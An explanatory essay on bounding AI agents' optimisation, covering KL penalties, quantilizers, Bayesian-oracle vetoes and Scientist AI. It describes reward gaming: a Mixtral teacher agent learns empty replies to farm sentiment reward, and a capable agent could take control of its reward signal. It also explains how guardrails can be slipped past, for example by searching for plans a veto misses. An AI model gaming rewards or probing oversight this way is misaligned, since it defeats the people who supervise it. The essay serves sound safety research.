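Developers often limit an agent's search by penalising it for departing from human behaviour. They first train a language model to predict human text, then train it further with rewards while keeping it close to the original. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's policy π and the predictor β:

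$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

Divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. An agent that always takes an action to which the predictor gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a divergence of 6.9 nats. If the predictor gives an action zero probability, the agent can't take it under any finite limit on divergence.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio, Russell and colleagues, 2024) shows why this may not constrain a capable agent. The predictor only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose these people would never disable an alarm, but the predictor is uncertain about this and gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that also disables the alarm 1% of the time has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the people.

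Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs a higher prior. Each hypothesis has a variant in which people behave the same way until some event E first happens, and then do whatever earns the most reward. The variant's program needs Δ more bits to describe E, the reward and a search for good plans, so its prior is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. If E has never happened, the two hypotheses have predicted all the data equally well, so no amount of data has changed the ratio of their probabilities.

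The imitator must therefore give the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least 2^−Δ once E occurs. An agent can wait for E and then switch to that behaviour, which adds a total of about Δ bits to its divergence from the imitator, however long the behaviour continues. If Δ is 20, the behaviour has a probability of about one in a million under the imitator, and the agent needs a divergence budget of only about 14 nats to adopt it permanently.

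More training data helps very little. With more data, more of the simplest events have already happened, but the authors prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so new situations that are easy to describe keep occurring.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the budget, not that a given agent will find it. The policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward leads to bad results, for example because the surest way to get that reward is to take control of the reward signal. Also, nobody can compute the ideal imitator.

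### An agent that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model served as both the student and the imitator. A separate sentiment model scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

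With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to give empty replies. The student also fell silent, and the sentiment model scored each silence as neutral, for a reliable reward of 0.5. The agent used most of the budget at the start, because after a few empty replies the imitator predicted more of them and continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent also gave empty replies but couldn't do so as consistently.

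An agent with a budget of 10 nats can always do something that the imitator would do in only one of 22,000 conversations. The authors doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would stay silent after a student wrote "I didn't want to bother you." In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the unmodified model above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

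Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the average divergence per word was lower. Developers who look only at that average could miss the change. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little divergence, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show. The authors acknowledge that it doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general.

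Their proposed alternative changes the imitator. For each action, it takes the lowest probability given by any hypothesis that is still plausible, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask a person for help. With two plausible hypotheses about what an operator would do when an alarm sounds, it works like this:

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
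| Wait | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Call a colleague | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Disable the alarm | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 30% |

If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the operator would. A KL budget measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same budget measured from the operator, and it rules out any action the operator would never take.

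The drawback is that the agent must sometimes stop and ask, although the probability of asking falls towards zero over time. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for a large model. The authors suggest using several models in place of the full set of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models may all miss the same hypothesis.

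### Quantilizers

Another way to limit a search is to stop short of the best plan. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. It starts from a base distribution D over plans, such as the plans people would propose, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. Its probability of choosing any plan a satisfies

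$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

so its expected cost, for any kind of harm the utility leaves out, is at most 1/q times the expected cost of drawing a plan from D.

Suppose one in 100,000 human plans would cause a disaster with a loss of 1,000, for an expected loss of 0.01. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% causes the disaster with a probability of at most one in 1,000, for an expected loss of at most 1. A maximiser whose utility ranks the disastrous plan first would choose it every time, for a loss of 1,000.

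Quantilizing also limits the optimizer's curse. If all plans are equally good and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 1, a plan chosen at random from the top 1% is overestimated by about 2.7 on average, however many plans there are. For a maximizer, the overestimate keeps growing with the number of plans.

The bound is weaker for an agent that acts many times. Over 1,000 independent decisions, people would have about a 1% chance of causing the disaster, while the quantilizer could have up to a 63% chance. The source of D also matters, because a learned imitator may assign a small positive probability to a plan that no person would propose, and the quantilizer can multiply that probability by 100.

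Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, finds that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the measured reward can overstate a plan's true value by any amount but understate it only by a limited amount. If the reward can understate the value without limit, pure imitation has the better guarantee. Quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on all three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. They clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, where a simulated robot hops on one leg, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. Even there, the guarantee didn't strictly apply, because the quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations.

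### A veto based on the worst plausible theory

Another system can also choose the plans, while the predictor blocks those it estimates to be too dangerous. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how such a guardrail could bound the true probability of harm without knowing which theory of the world is correct.

They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Averaging the members' risk estimates could let the others outvote the member who is right. Taking the highest estimate is safe, but it lets the least credible member block everything. They instead take the highest estimate among theories that are plausible enough. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked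 above it.

Suppose an agent wants to switch off a cooling pump for repairs, and the guardrail considers three theories about the backup pump:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The backup works | 70% | 0.1% |
| The backup starts slowly | 25% | 1% |
| The backup is broken | 5% | 40% |

The average probability of harm is 2.3%. With α at 0.1, the guardrail drops the third theory and reports a bound of 1%, below the average. With α at 0.04, it keeps all three theories and reports a bound of 40%.

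The paper proves that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The data don't have to be independent samples, so the result covers an agent whose actions affect what it observes. If the three theories began with equal priors, setting α to 0.04 gives a guarantee of about 88%, and 0.1 gives only about 70%. With more theories, each has a smaller prior, so the same guarantee requires a smaller α.

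The experiments show how much this can reduce an agent's earnings. An agent chose among ten slot-machine arms for up to 25 turns, and the machine exploded and killed the agent if a payout went above a limit. There were 1,024 possible theories about the payouts, so a 95% guarantee would need an α below about 0.00005. With a very low α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average.

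Excessive caution is hard to avoid because some simple theories fit any amount of data and still treat a harmless action as dangerous. They resemble the twins in the theorem about imitators. In such a theory, everything works as usual until a certain event, after which the action causes harm. One suggested remedy is a human mentor who demonstrates safe actions.

A limit on the risk of each action may also allow too much risk over a whole task. Even when the guardrail used the true theory, the agent often died under a limit of 10% risk per turn, since taking that risk on 25 turns gives a 93% chance of death.

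The bound is also hard to compute, because each time the agent proposes an action, the guardrail has to search for the plausible theory under which that action is most dangerous. Finding a theory that predicts harm is a good reason to reject the action, but an incomplete search can miss such a theory and set the bound too low. Unlike a planner, the search doesn't produce a certificate that a small program could check. The authors hope that neural networks trained to propose these theories will make the search practical, but they list the effect of the networks' errors as an open problem. An agent could learn to look for plans whose dangers the networks tend to miss.

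### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a larger system of this kind, Scientist AI, in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out its design and a safety argument. Much of the team works at LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal. The researchers worry that systems trained to imitate or please people may pick up goals nobody specified, so they want a predictor that can describe agents and their goals without having any goals of its own.

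The design has three stages:

1. Software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. Measurements and proofs count as facts. Most other text becomes a record that a certain source made a certain statement, so a web page about a flat Earth is evidence about its author and not about the Earth.
2. The predictor learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior over true-or-false statements. It can first generate possible explanations, estimate how probable each is and average over them. This also leaves a trace for people to inspect.
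3. Ordinary code, called the scaffold, decides what to do with each prediction. Before releasing it, the scaffold asks the predictor how much the release would increase the probability of a specified harm, and withholds it if the increase is too large.

Training must never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. For instance, developers may not choose between two versions by seeing which led to better outcomes after release, because that would favour predictors that influence events. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, which matters for self-fulfilling predictions, such as a forecast that a bank will fail. When several forecasts would each come true if released, the scaffold must choose among them by a written rule that people can audit.

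The guardrail measures increases in the probability of harm in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. With a limit of 0.7, it allows any answer that at most doubles the odds. If the odds start at one in a million, one doubling adds little risk, but 20 doublings raise the probability of harm to about 51%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that individually acceptable answers may add up to a large risk. Their safety argument has to assume that, if the predictor is exactly right, the whole sequence stays within a separate limit.

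### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Real training only approximates the posterior, and the 2026 paper's main theorem concerns the predictors it might produce on the way. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than the limit for the whole sequence. Then

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

At each level of fit to the training target, some fraction of predictors is dangerous before training starts. R is the largest of these fractions, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

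The authors argue that R is tiny for harms that need many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They expect C to be small because training does not reward dangerous effects.

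The theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. That assumption would be risky because one misconception, such as the belief that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes in the example. If one in 1,000 predictors had this misconception at some level of fit, R would be at least 0.001. Further training on questions about harm might correct the misconception, but the bound would stay weak because it uses the worst level of fit.

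Neither number can be computed in practice. The paper suggests searching for dangerous predictors among many trained and untrained ones, which could show that an estimate of R is too low but couldn't confirm that the estimate is right. For readers who doubt the assumption about C, the paper also shows that as training approaches the exact posterior, the system becomes as safe as that posterior would be. This simpler result gives no assurance about a predictor whose training stopped early.

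The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, or errors caused by missing data. The paper sets requirements for a system that nobody has yet built.

### What the other system does with a forecast

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor first estimates the benefits, the harms and how uncertain they are. The paper treats these estimates as one layer of protection and adds independent verification and operational controls, which would still work if the estimates were wrong.

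A forecast does not make an agent safer if the agent misreads it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a language-model agent handling an appeal to restore a video. A safety predictor returned a risk of zero along with a general instruction to produce a safer next action. The agent took this as confirmation that it had met all the conditions for its plan and went ahead unchanged, although it had queried the predictor about risk, not about whether those conditions held. A veto in separate code that checks each condition itself would make this mistake less likely.

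A veto can also account for uncertainty. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests giving the guardrail a range of harm probabilities instead of a single number, so that it can allow an action, block it or defer the decision. With a 5% limit, for example, it could allow an action with a range of 1% to 3%, block one with 8% to 20%, and refer one with 1% to 20% to a person. This reduces the number of safe actions blocked out of caution, provided that someone is available who knows more than the predictor.

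### Guaranteed safe AI and learned world models

The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues covers guardrails of this kind. The theories or the predictor serve as the world model, the definition of harm is the specification, and the rule that compares risk with a limit is the verifier. Under their definition, however, a world model needs to do more than forecast well. It should include every effect of the AI system that matters to the specification and, where possible, include too much rather than too little.

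Model errors add up over a plan, so a verifier can allow for them only if there is a known limit on the error in every state the plan could reach. If the model's probabilities are never off by more than 0.001 per step, a 100-step plan with a predicted risk of 2% has a true risk of at most 12%. An average error of 0.001 on test data would not support this bound, because a planner may choose a plan that leads to the few states where the model is badly wrong.

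*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that verifiers can analyse. It points to early results in which researchers have learned world models whose simplification error they can measure, and have used learned models to improve policies with a safety guarantee. But a model of how an AI system affects a city or an economy is far harder to build. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority and notes that sound simplifications of physical laws are still difficult to construct.

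### Defining harm

All these vetoes need a definition of harm. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that writing one that withstands strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They argue that their definition doesn't have to be that good, because it affects only the guardrail and the predictor isn't trained to pursue it as a goal. The developers can write it in ordinary language, and the predictor can consider several interpretations. An action's estimated risk rises if the action is harmful under any plausible interpretation.

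This reply is convincing as long as nothing searches for gaps in the definition. An agent that keeps proposing plans until one passes is searching for those gaps, even if it doesn't intend harm.

The records of past harm can also mislead. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are right, no data can distinguish the two. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories, so it can block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided its definition of harm includes tampering.

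### Asking a predictor for plans

A predictor with no goals becomes part of an agent when someone writes a loop that generates plans, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to cure a disease, and keeps the plan with the highest estimate. The predictor's training is unchanged, but the optimizer's curse now applies to its answers. Asking the predictor what researchers probably did, given that they found a cure, avoids the explicit search, but conditioning on success favours plans that depend on luck.

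Bengio and colleagues accept that people may use the predictor in this way. They propose keeping the goal and the search in code that people can read, and having the guardrail check each plan. This is an improvement on a network with hidden goals, but the search may still find harmful plans that the guardrail misses. If the guardrail misses one harmful plan in 1,000 and the loop tries 1,000 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%, assuming the misses are independent. The guardrail could count earlier attempts as evidence, since its design allows it to consider past queries, or the scaffold could limit how many plans the loop may submit.

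*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a separate objection, that if a guardrail must be as capable as the agent it oversees, people might as well replace the untrusted agent with the trusted guardrail. That may be best where it is possible. But companies already run agents they don't fully trust, and judging a plan can be easier than inventing it.

Quantilizing could make the guardrail's test results more useful. Suppose one in 100,000 human plans is harmful and the guardrail misses one in 1,000 of those, so that one human plan in 100 million is both harmful and approved. If the guardrail approves nearly all harmless plans, picking at random from the 1% of approved plans with the highest utility raises the probability of a harmful choice to at most about one in a million. This holds even if the missed plans have the highest utility of all, because the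 quantilizer can't make any plan more than 100 times as likely as it was among the approved plans. The scaffold would have to give up plans that people would almost never think of, including some of the best.
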